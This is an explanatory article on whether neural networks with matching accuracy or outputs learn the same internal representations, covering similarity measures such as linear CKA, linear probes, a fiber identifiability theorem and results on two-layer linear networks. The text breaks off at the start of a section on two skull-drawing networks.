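# Whether neural networks learn representations that are both accurate and consistent

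## What accuracy measures and what it means for a representation to be consistent

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple computing units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another through adjustable connections called weights. Training adjusts the weights on example data until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The usual measure of a trained network is accuracy, the share of new inputs for which it gives the correct answer. While computing each answer, the network also produces a pattern of internal activity, called its representation of the input, which accuracy does not measure.

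Suppose two networks each classify 98% of a set of handwritten digits correctly. Both would do about equally well on similar digits, but the scores don't show whether they misclassify the same digits or group the digits internally in the same way. The internal grouping matters when studying how a network works, because a finding about one trained network may not hold for another. Neuroscientists, for example, often compare activity in the visual cortex with activity in a single trained image classifier. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained the same classifiers many times and concluded, in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, that such work may need groups of networks instead.

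### The parts of a small image classifier

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, used a small network that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer slides 32 small filters over the image, and a pooling step shrinks the resulting grids by keeping the largest value in each patch. A second layer applies 64 filters, and another pooling step leaves 64 grids of 7 by 7, or 3,136 numbers. The next layer combines these into 128 units, and the last layer turns their values into ten scores, one per digit. The network's answer is the digit with the highest score.

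The representation of an image at the 128-unit layer is the list of 128 values that the layer produces for that image. For $N$ images, these lists form an $N \times 128$ table $R$, with one row per image and one column per unit. The head, in this case the last layer, turns the representation into an output. The predictor is the whole map from pixels to answer, $f = c \circ h$, which applies the head $c$ to the representation $h$. The researcher chooses where to split the network. Splitting it after the second pooling step, for example, gives a representation of 3,136 numbers and a head of two layers.

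A training run begins with random weights, processes the images in small batches, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. The random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the images, come from a random number generator, which starts from a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights.

### Equal scores, equal answers, equal representations

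Accuracy can match while individual answers differ. In the following example two networks classify ten digits, and each gets eight right.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digit | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Network A | **5** | **3** | 1 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Network B | 3 | 8 | **7** | **1** | 0 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

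Prediction disagreement is the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. If network A gets only items 1 and 2 wrong on a ten-item test and network B gets only items 3 and 4 wrong, both score 80% and they disagree on four items. If both gave the same wrong answers to the same two items, they would still score 80% but disagree on none. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), shows that for error rates $e$ and $e'$, disagreement lies between $|e - e'|$ and the smaller of $e + e'$ and 1. Two networks with 80% accuracy can therefore disagree on 0% to 40% of inputs, while two with 99% accuracy can disagree on at most 2%.

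Disagreement between similarly accurate models has several names. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) lists predictive multiplicity, the Rashomon effect and churn, an industry term for changes in predictions that don't improve accuracy but can disrupt systems built around the old model. Such disagreement is common in large models. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), pairs of language models that both scored above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, gave different answers on 16% to 38% of its questions. The study compared different models rather than repeated runs of the same model.

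Two networks with the same representation and the same head must give the same answers, and so have the same accuracy. But equal accuracy does not guarantee the same answers, and Klabunde and colleagues note that matching outputs can come from dissimilar representations. They also note that when outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) proves a theorem about which properties of a representation the predictor determines. Outputs that match on the inputs tested may not match on others, since easy test items can hide differences that unusual inputs would reveal.

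Mutlu measured each level in an experiment with 20 pairs of the digit network. Both networks in a pair started from the same weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 before 5 to 9 and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then received 10,000 identical updates on all ten digits. Afterward, their accuracies differed by 0.25 percentage points on average, and they disagreed on 2.74% of answers. The average error rates were 1.4% and 1.5%, so if all these figures refer to the same test images, the disagreement was close to the 2.9% maximum that those error rates allow. Their representations averaged about 0.85 across two layers on linear CKA, a similarity score on which 1 means perfect agreement. The task is easy and the network tiny, so the gaps may differ in size in larger systems.

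### Retraining and noise

Consistency is the degree to which repeated training runs give the same representation. Stability under noise is the degree to which a representation keeps its structure when something disturbs it. Consistency is a property of a training recipe, so measuring it takes at least two runs. Stability can be measured in a single trained network by recording its activity before and after adding the disturbance. One property can be present without the other. For example, a network's 128 values might barely move when a few pixels change, while a second run of the same recipe produces an equally stable network that groups the digits quite differently.

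Noise can be random changes to the input, such as an image's pixels, to the network's weights, or to the training data. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse the first two in a simple class of networks and find that they put different demands on the representation, so a claim of stability means little unless it specifies the type of noise. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) studied noise in the training data. It replaced each label in a set of small photographs with a random one at a fixed probability, then trained two identical networks from the same starting weights on separate portions of the data. Like a test of consistency, this experiment compares two runs, but it varies the data and keeps the starting weights fixed.

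The least obvious source is the hardware's arithmetic. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel threads, and the order can change from run to run. Two runs with the same seed can then diverge over thousands of updates. Mutlu set his software to use deterministic algorithms, which fix the order but run somewhat more slowly.

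### When two representations count as the same

Two representations can't be compared by matching unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Swapping units 5 and 90 in the 128-unit layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. There are about $4 \times 10^{215}$ orderings of 128 units, and training doesn't favour any of them. If the second network has 256 units, a one-to-one pairing isn't even possible. The output layer doesn't have this problem, because the score for "3" means the same thing in every network.

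Comparing representations therefore requires an equivalence, which is a stated set of changes to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues arrange the common equivalences in a hierarchy. The more changes an equivalence ignores, the more easily two networks count as alike.

The strictest useful definition of consistency allows two representations to differ only in the order of their units. They match if reordering the columns of one gives the other, so a unit that responds to closed loops, for example, must have a counterpart in the second network.

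Equivalence up to rotation is looser. It treats the 128 values for an image as a point in 128-dimensional space and allows all the points to be rotated or reflected together, written $R \mapsto RQ$ with $Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I$. Reordering is a special case. These transformations preserve every distance and angle between images but not the individual units, since each new unit is a mixture of old ones. If an axis has its own meaning, as in word representations built with an axis from "dark" to "bright", rotation discards that meaning. Most measures also allow uniform scaling, which multiplies all values by one positive constant.

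A still looser standard treats two representations as equivalent if they differ by any invertible linear map, $R \mapsto RA$, where $A$ may stretch some directions and squeeze others as long as the change can be undone. Raghu and colleagues argued for this standard in 2017 by considering the next layer. If that layer multiplies its input by weights $W$, replacing $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ cancels the change exactly, because $(RA)(A^{-1}W) = RW$. The output stays the same, so the two versions look interchangeable.

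Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, reply that this allows too much. They prove that any score unaffected by invertible linear maps takes the same value for all representations whose rank equals the number of examples, which is only possible when there are at least as many units as examples. Mutlu compared his networks on 2,000 test images, fewer than the 3,136 values after the second pooling step. He condensed those values by averaging over each grid. Without that step, such a score could fail to tell any two networks apart at that layer. Kornblith and colleagues add that training depends on scale, since gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. They also observe that networks from different seeds tend to agree on their directions of largest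 variation, an agreement that is lost when an equivalence ignores scale. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that batch normalization, a common step that rescales each unit's activity, is an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour.

The two camps are partly answering different questions. Stretching a representation makes no difference to what a later layer could compute from it, which is Raghu's concern, but it does matter for what training actually produces, which is Kornblith's.

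A last option is to compare only neighbours. Two representations match if every image has the same nearest images in both, whatever the exact distances. This criterion is weak in one respect, because it allows curved distortions that no linear map could undo, so two networks can share all their neighbours with no linear map between them. It is not simply weaker than the others, however, because stretching one direction can change which image is nearest, and so two networks that are equivalent up to an invertible linear map can have different neighbours.

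Whether two networks "have the same representation" depends on which definition of equivalence the researcher uses. The blog essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* attributes most disputes in the field to this choice and says that researchers largely agree on the facts.

### Measures of similarity

Representations are almost never exactly equivalent in practice, so researchers score how close they come. Many of these scores start from a similarity matrix, whose entry $S_{ij}$ measures how alike the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$ are. The entry is often the dot product, which gives $S = RR^{\mathsf T}$. For $N$ inputs the matrix is $N \times N$ however many units the layer has, so networks of different widths can be compared without matching their units. Mehrer and colleagues use distances instead of similarities, and define "representational consistency" as the squared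 correlation between two networks' distance matrices. For 1,000 images, this compares 499,500 distances from each network.

Linear centered kernel alignment, or linear CKA, is the score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed. One first subtracts each unit's average activity from its column. For two representations $R$ and $R'$ of the same inputs,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\lVert R'^{\mathsf T}R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\mathsf T}R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^{\mathsf T}R'\rVert_F},$$

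where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the products of matching entries in the two similarity matrices. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotation, reordering and uniform scaling leave linear CKA unchanged, while unequal stretching usually lowers it. Directions of large variation dominate the result, so two networks can score near 1 and still differ in a faint direction. When inputs are fewer than units the usual estimate is biased, and Klabunde and colleagues point to a corrected version. Like most such measures, it compares one layer with one other layer, as Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, point out, and a whole network has many.

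Regression takes a more direct route and tries to predict one representation from the other. One looks for the matrix $W$ that brings $RW$ closest to $R'$ and reports the fraction of variation explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \lVert R' - RW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R'\rVert_F^2}.$$

The score depends on which representation is used to predict the other, so a rich representation may predict a poor one perfectly while the reverse prediction fails. Applying any invertible linear map to the predicting representation leaves the score unchanged, because $W$ absorbs the map, but stretching the predicted representation changes how much each direction counts toward the score. If the predicting representation has as many linearly independent units as there are inputs, the fit is perfect regardless of what it predicts, so a regression score is informative only with many inputs or on held-out inputs.

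Neighbour-based scores count shared neighbours. For each input $i$ one takes the set $N_k(i)$ of its $k$ nearest inputs in the first representation and $N'_k(i)$ in the second, and averages the overlap:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argued that large models are converging on a shared representation, made this measure prominent. The paper first tried CKA, but found only a very weak trend and judged CKA's definition of alignment too strict for its purpose. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses, the formula uses only the identity of the neighbours, not their distances once the lists exist. The score also depends on $k$ and on the number of inputs, $N$. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that it rises trivially to 1 as $k$ approaches the size of the whole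 collection. Two unrelated representations would share a fraction $k/(N-1)$ of neighbours by chance, which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

A case small enough to check by hand shows how much the scores can differ. Four images produce the values (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2) in two units of a first network, which are the corners of a rectangle with sides 1 and 2. The table compares this network with four possible second networks. Regression predicts the second network's values from the first's, and the neighbour score uses $k = 1$.

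| Arrangement in the second network | Regression $R^2$ | Linear CKA | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rectangle, rotated or with the units exchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both short sides three times as long | 1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Both long sides three times as long | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| One short side half as long, the other unchanged | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

When the short sides triple, the regression score is perfect, linear CKA is middling, and the neighbour score is zero because every image now has a different nearest neighbour. Using only four points exaggerates the effect, but real layers also contain directions that one network stretches more than another.

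### Linear probes

A linear probe tests more narrowly whether a representation contains a particular piece of information in a form that a simple classifier can use. The researcher freezes the trained network, runs labelled inputs through it, and records the activity at one layer. The researcher then trains a new linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of the recorded values, to predict the label from that activity, and measures its accuracy on fresh inputs. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method and found that classes became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. The label can differ from the one the network was trained on. *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to language models that read program code, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example.

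Researchers train a probe separately from the network's own head, so high probe accuracy does not show that the head uses the information. Equal probe accuracy also does not show that two representations are the same, because a probe with enough training data can adjust its weights to compensate for a stretch or a rotation, as the next layer of a network can. Mutlu fitted probes to the 128-unit layer of his paired networks. With 500 labelled images per digit, the probes' average accuracies differed by 0.09 percentage points, although the pairs' linear CKA scores were well below the score for a match. With 50 images per digit, the difference was 0.58 points. Both networks held the information about the digits, but one held it in a form that was slightly easier to learn from a few examples.

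## Mathematical results: predictions do not determine the representation

Two mathematical papers show that networks' internal differences can remain even when their answers match exactly. Mutlu's comparison left this open because the digit networks gave slightly different answers. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Vasileios Sevetlidis works out which properties of a representation follow from the predictor, whatever the type of network. Braun and colleagues study networks simple enough to solve exactly, and describe every setting of the weights that performs a task as well as possible and the representations that result.

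### When the predictor determines a property

Many pairs $(h, c)$ of a representation and a head can produce the same predictor $f = c \circ h$. Sevetlidis calls the set of all admissible pairs that produce a given predictor a fiber. A pair is admissible if it belongs to the class of models under discussion, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The main theorem is that one can infer a property of the representation from the predictor exactly when that property is the same for every pair in the fiber.

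The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. If every pair in the fiber agrees, anyone who knows the predictor can check any one pair that produces it. If two pairs disagree, they still give the same output for every input, so no input-output test can show which of them the network contains.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, $U$ and $V$, and the correct answer depends only on $U$. One network's representation contains only $U$. Another's contains both numbers, and its head computes the answer from $U$ alone. The two networks give the same answer for every input, but only the first has discarded $V$. If both networks are admissible, we can't tell from a network's predictions whether it has discarded $V$.

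Any property that the predictor leaves open also stays open for someone who knows only the accuracy, since many predictors share the same score.

### Adding information that the head ignores

The example with two numbers generalizes to any network. Take a representation $h$, a head $c$, and any quantity $q$ that one can compute from the input. Append $q$ to the representation and let the head ignore it:

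$$h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

The new head receives the old representation $h(x)$ together with $q(x)$, drops $q(x)$, and applies $c$ to $h(x)$. Its output is still $c(h(x))$ for every input, so accuracy, confidence and every individual mistake stay the same, even though the representation now also contains $q(x)$.

Sevetlidis applies this construction to several properties that researchers often attribute to networks. A minimal representation holds only the information that the task needs, so appending any other information makes it no longer minimal. Appending many varied numbers undoes compression. A representation may contain no information about a nuisance variable, such as the background behind an object, but setting $q$ to that variable adds it. If a representation stays the same when an image rotates, appending a number that changes with the rotation removes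 this invariance. A similar addition breaks equivariance, the property that the representation changes in a prescribed way whenever the input does. Appending an attribute also lets a linear probe recover it from a representation where it previously couldn't.

Similarity scores are just as exposed. Let $R$ be the original table of activities, with each column centred, and let $q$ be a centred column that is uncorrelated with every column of $R$. Multiplying $q$ by a constant $t$ before appending it gives a linear CKA between the old and new representations of

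$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{t^2\lVert q\rVert^2}{\lVert R^{\mathsf T}R\rVert_F}.$$

At $\rho = 1$ the score is 0.71, and it approaches 0 as $t$ grows, although the two networks agree on every input.

A wide layer followed by a small linear head has room for $q$, even though real layers have a fixed width and no spare unit. The last layer of the digit network turns 128 values into ten scores, so at least 118 independent directions in that 128-dimensional space have no effect on the scores. Information in those directions changes the representation without changing the output, provided that the earlier layers can compute it.

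Sevetlidis also carried out the construction on trained image classifiers. One had a 512-unit representation and predicted with 93.0% accuracy whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, were smiling. Sevetlidis appended each of the dataset's 39 other attributes to this representation in turn, used a head that ignored the addition, and trained linear probes on the representation with and without it. The probes' scores rose to the maximum for all 39 attributes, while none of the classifier's predictions changed. Appending a random number, or the attribute values in shuffled order, barely changed the probes' scores.

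The construction guarantees this result, since a probe can read the appended number. The scores before the change are more informative. They are measured in AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Probes on the original representation already scored 0.977 for baldness and 0.973 for eyeglasses, although the training labels covered only smiling. The lowest reported score was 0.680, for big lips. On OfficeHome, a set of object photographs and drawings from four sources, or domains, a probe on an object classifier identified the domain of 66.7% of images. On PACS, a similar dataset, the figure was 94.9%. Both classifiers started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which may account for some of the extra information. A trained network can evidently carry much more information than its task requires, whether or not its heads use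 it.

Two networks can also reach the same predictor by discarding different information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats representational similarity as a special case of functional similarity, in which the task is to reconstruct the input. For a less demanding task, a network needs to keep only the information about the target, and it can discard more when the task requires less detail. One digit classifier might discard the thickness of the strokes and another their slant, and both could still name every digit.

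### Model classes that restore the inference

The theorem depends on which pairs are admissible, so a narrower model class can make it possible again to infer a property from the outputs. Sevetlidis gives the example of a class with injective heads, which never give the same output for two different representations. When an image is flipped from left to right, the output of an injective head stays the same if, and only if, the representation does. One can therefore check from the outputs alone whether the flip changes the representation.

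Injectivity is a demanding condition. The digit network's last layer has at least 118 directions that don't affect the scores, so it is injective only if no two representations differ purely along those directions. If the output is only the chosen digit and not the ten scores, the mapping can't be injective, because it takes thousands of different representations to ten answers.

A very narrow layer may leave no room for extra information, and an architecture with built-in symmetry may exclude representations that break the symmetry. Each restriction helps only with properties that are the same across all the remaining pairs. Sevetlidis also considers a rule that selects one pair for each predictor, as a training procedure might. One can then infer the property from the predictor and the rule. A training procedure would not be such a rule if two random seeds led to the same predictor with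 different representations. The most direct remedy is to record the network's internal activity, which provides evidence that the outputs do not.

### Matched accuracy on Waterbirds

The appended numbers in the CelebA demonstration were artificial, so Sevetlidis also compared networks whose differences came from training. These networks classified images from the Waterbirds dataset as waterbirds or landbirds. The birds appear against water or land, and this background is a nuisance variable. Each network was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet and fitted with a linear head.

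Plain training reduced only the error on the bird labels. The other methods also constrained the representation. Two used a bottleneck to limit how much information it could carry, and one of these was a variational bottleneck, which penalizes information about the input. Another method penalized changes in the representation when the image was slightly altered, and a contrastive method made the representations of images in the same class more similar. The researchers ran each method with ten seeds. For each seed, they chose the constrained network whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to those of the plainly trained network.

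| Training method | Test accuracy | Background probe | Change under alteration | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.7% | 88.7% | 0.387 | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 0.278 | 1.9 |
| Variational bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% | 0.444 | 1.8 |
| Penalty on change | 89.0% | 89.3% | 0.326 | 20.8 |
| Contrastive | 88.8% | 89.3% | 0.361 | 18.7 |

The background probe is a linear probe for water or land, and its score is the average of its accuracies on the two backgrounds. The change under alteration is how far a representation moves when the image changes, divided by the representation's length. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions over which the activity spreads.

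Test accuracies lie within 1.3 percentage points of one another, while effective rank ranges from 1.8 to 35.7. The representations' properties also vary separately. Both bottlenecks produced very compressed representations, but the variational one made them less steady under alteration than plain training did. The penalty on change made representations steadier but left the background as readable as before. Adversarial training intended to make representations insensitive to the background lowered effective rank by 32.3 on average, but lowered the background probe's score by only 0.4 points. Effective rank also varied widely under plain training, with a standard deviation of 18.9 across ten seeds.

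These networks had similar accuracy but did not make the same predictions. Plain training had an error rate of 12.3% and the variational bottleneck 11.2%, so the two could disagree on up to 23.5% of images. Average accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background ranged from 54.5% to 63.1% across methods, though it also varied by 8 to 12 points between seeds of the same method. The experiment supports the weaker claim that networks with similar accuracy can have very different representations. Because it deliberately changed the training objective, it gives little evidence about how much representations vary between runs of one fixed recipe.

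Sevetlidis came closer to identical predictors by selecting pairs of networks whose answers nearly matched. Three pairs trained on a coloured version of MNIST disagreed on fewer than 2% of answers and had CKA scores between 0.86 and 0.89. Three pairs trained on CelebA disagreed on fewer than 5% and had CKA scores between 0.91 and 0.92.

### The solutions of a two-layer linear network

The fiber theorem shows that a representation can vary behind a fixed predictor. It doesn't show how far the variation can go on a given task, or whether some representations have advantages over others. Braun and colleagues answer both questions for two-layer linear networks, which compute

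$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x.$$

The first matrix turns the input $x$ into hidden activity $W_1x$, and the second turns the hidden activity into the output. With no nonlinear step between them, the two layers compute the same function as the single matrix $W_2W_1$. But the network still has a hidden representation, and its equations are simple enough to solve in full.

A perfect solution in this setting is a pair of matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, with the lowest possible squared error on the training data, even if that error is not zero. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, the product $W_2W_1$ must solve ordinary linear regression on those data. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, gives another perfect solution because $Q^{-1}$ and $Q$ cancel in the product, as Raghu and colleagues pointed out.

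The weights have more freedom than this, because some directions of variation in the data do not help to predict the target. The hidden layer can carry this variation, even mixed with the useful part, as long as the second layer can cancel it. The weights for directions that never occur in the training data can take any value without affecting the training error. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image.

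Braun and colleagues divide the perfect solutions into four overlapping classes, according to what else a solution minimizes. In the table, the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, and all norms are sums of squared entries.

| Class of perfect solution | Quantity it minimizes | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Training error only | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ | Almost arbitrary |
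| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Unique |

Least-squares solutions keep the overall map small, so their output ignores directions that the training data lack, but they do not otherwise constrain the hidden layer. In both minimum-norm classes, by contrast, the training data determine the hidden activity up to a rotation or reflection, which does not change the similarity matrix. Two such networks can therefore have exactly the same similarity matrix even when their individual units look unrelated.

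The two minimum-norm classes generally have different similarity matrices. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with 16 items in a hierarchy, where, for example, a pea is alive, a plant and a vegetable. The inputs were random vectors, and the targets listed each item's place in the hierarchy. In the solutions with minimum representation norm, items close together in the hierarchy had similar hidden activity. In those with minimum weight norm, the similarities in hidden activity reflected both the hierarchy and accidental similarities between the input vectors. The two classes coincide when the inputs are whitened, meaning that the input variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Among the general solutions, the researchers found one whose hidden values formed the shape of an elephant. It solved the task perfectly, but its similarity matrix was unrelated to the hierarchy.

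This freedom affects the measures researchers use to compare networks and brains. Braun and colleagues let the weights of small networks drift at random within one class of perfect solutions, then compared the hidden layers. How well regression predicted one network's activity from another's depended mainly on the classes of the two solutions, and less on whether the networks computed the same function. Activity in a least-squares solution often predicted activity in other networks well, even those computing a different function, because it also carried input variation that its own task didn't need. Correlations between distance matrices fluctuated if either network was a least-squares solution and stayed constant if both were minimum-norm solutions. If one had minimum weight norm and the other minimum representation norm, the match was constant but imperfect, even when both computed the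 same function.

### Generalization and noise in a two-input example

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show which demands constrain the representation. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is the input itself. In network A, both weight matrices are the identity, so each layer passes its input on unchanged. Network B has

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = W_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

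Both networks reproduce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly. In network A, the inputs produce hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0, so the network represents them as unrelated. In network B, they produce (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, so the network represents them as fairly similar. The arrangement of the hidden vectors differs even though neither network can discard anything about the input it has to reproduce.

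Good performance on new data doesn't remove this freedom. Test error depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which is the identity in both networks, so A and B would make the same errors on any test set. Braun and colleagues prove a more general result about perfect solutions that also have the lowest possible error on a second dataset. The second dataset constrains the product in directions that the first one lacked, but the hidden layer can still have similarity matrices unrelated to the task.

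Noise in the inputs doesn't determine the representation either. If random noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ reaches every input variable, the output shifts by $W_2W_1\xi$. Averaged over the noise, the training loss (half the mean squared error) rises by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2.$$

The effect of input noise on the loss also depends only on the product. The product's squared norm is 2 for both networks, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the loss of each by 0.01. Least-squares solutions have the smallest product norm by definition, which makes them the most robust to input noise, but their similarity matrices are still almost arbitrary.

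Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in the second layer multiplies the hidden activity, so it does more damage when the activity is large. An error in the first layer passes through $W_2$, so it does more damage when $W_2$ is large. With $P$ training examples, and with noise variances in the two layers scaled to simplify the formula, Braun and colleagues find an expected loss of

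$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 + c\right),$$

where $c$ is the same for all perfect solutions. The solutions with minimum representation norm are therefore the most robust to weight noise, and they have a unique similarity matrix. Other noise variances change the result only by multiplicative constants.

In the example, $X$ is the identity, so the weight-noise cost is the sum of the squared norms of the two weight matrices. This sum is $2 + 2 = 4$ for network A and $3 + 3 = 6$ for network B. If every weight receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected loss is 0.0202 for A and 0.0302 for B.

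No network with two hidden units can do better than A on this task. Any first layer stretches the plane by some factor $s_1$ in one direction and $s_2$ in a perpendicular one, and the second layer must undo both. The cost is therefore

$$s_1^2 + \frac{1}{s_1^2} + s_2^2 + \frac{1}{s_2^2}.$$

The sum of a positive number and its reciprocal is at least 2, and equals 2 only when the number is 1. The minimum cost is therefore 4, and reaching it requires a first layer that only rotates or reflects the plane. The two hidden vectors then stay perpendicular and keep their length. Network B stretches by factors of 1.62 and 0.62, which gives its cost of 6.

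The weight-noise cost also includes information that the head doesn't use. Suppose network A gains a third hidden unit that adds the two inputs and has outgoing weights of zero. The hidden vectors become (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with a cosine of 0.5. The outputs and the input-noise cost don't change, but the weight-noise cost rises from 4 to 6 because noise moves the outgoing weights away from zero, which lets the unit's activity affect the output.

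The theorem gives a unique similarity matrix at the optimum, but networks close to the optimum may still differ noticeably. Replacing the upper-right entry of B's first layer with 0.316, and using the inverse of the new matrix as the second layer, gives a cost of 4.2. This is only 5% above the minimum, yet the cosine between the hidden vectors is already 0.30.

When noise affects inputs and weights together, Braun and colleagues show for whitened inputs that the most robust solutions belong to the minimum-norm classes and again have a unique similarity matrix. With correlated inputs, the best solution depends on the statistics of the data, and they don't derive a general formula for it.

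### Tests with nonlinear networks on MNIST

Most practical networks are nonlinear, and nobody has a complete description of the solutions for these networks, even those with two layers. Braun and colleagues therefore tested particular cases. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, using the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. They started with small weights, which tend to produce representations shaped by the task. After training, the similarity matrix reflected the digit classes.

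The researchers then changed the weights so that the hidden activity on 1,024 training images, viewed as a picture, showed two elephants. A constraint in the optimization kept the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set. So representations can change greatly without affecting any training classification. But the constraint applied only to the predicted digit. The ten scores and the answers to new images could change, so the two networks were not the same predictor in the sense of the fiber theorem.

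A stricter experiment used changes that preserve the function exactly. Starting from eight trained networks, the researchers made four kinds of altered copy:

- Scaled copies had larger incoming weights and correspondingly smaller outgoing weights for each hidden unit. A ReLU unit's output grows in proportion to its input, so the two changes cancel.
- Copies with nuisance units had additional hidden units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, much like the information that the head ignores in Sevetlidis's construction.
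- Copies with duplicated units had repeated hidden units with proportionately smaller outgoing weights.
- Copies with null-space changes had different first-layer weights in input directions that the training images never use. These copies give the same outputs for any input without activity in those directions.

With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error, in line with the result that generalization doesn't determine the representation. Input noise harmed only the copies with null-space changes, because it introduced activity in directions that had none before. Weight noise raised test error no faster in those copies than in the originals, but raised it faster in the other three kinds. The increase was smaller with duplicated units than in the scaled and nuisance versions, because independent errors in repeated units partly average out.

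This pattern agrees with the linear theory, though it is weaker evidence about similarity matrices than it may seem. Scaling every unit by the same factor, or repeating every unit the same number of times, multiplies the similarity matrix by a constant, which linear CKA ignores. Of the three changes that made networks more vulnerable to weight noise, only the nuisance units altered the pattern of similarities between images. The scaled and duplicated copies show that vulnerability to weight noise also depends on differences that many comparison methods are designed to ignore.

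### Possible solutions and trained networks

Both papers describe possible solutions without establishing which ones gradient descent usually finds. Braun and colleagues assume no learning algorithm, so their classes include solutions that training might never reach. They produced the elephants with a separate optimization that targeted that picture, whereas ordinary training from small weights had produced a representation organized by digit. Sevetlidis likewise treats the optimizer, the architecture and the starting weights as mechanisms that select one pair from a fiber, while the theorem concerns the whole fiber.

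The choice among representations is probably far from arbitrary. Braun and colleagues cite research suggesting that gradient descent is more likely to reach some solutions than others, even when all fit the data equally well. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes a two-layer linear network towards the minimum weight norm, where the similarity matrix is unique. Sevetlidis also notes theorems showing that, under further assumptions, the representation is unique up to a linear map.

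Even when training favors certain solutions, different runs may reach different ones, particularly in nonlinear networks, which the uniqueness proofs don't cover. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. They report that networks that perform equally well can develop very different internal solutions.

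## Networks with matching outputs and different internals

Braun and colleagues deliberately built the elephant network, and the Waterbirds comparison used a modified training objective to shape the representations. Other researchers have checked that networks produce good outputs and then examined their representations, which nobody designed. These networks draw a picture, predict the orbits of planets, or predict the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex.

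### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce the same image of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the whole image, so the image shows the network's output for every input on the grid. Each hidden unit's activity can be drawn the same way, which shows how the skull takes shape from layer to layer.

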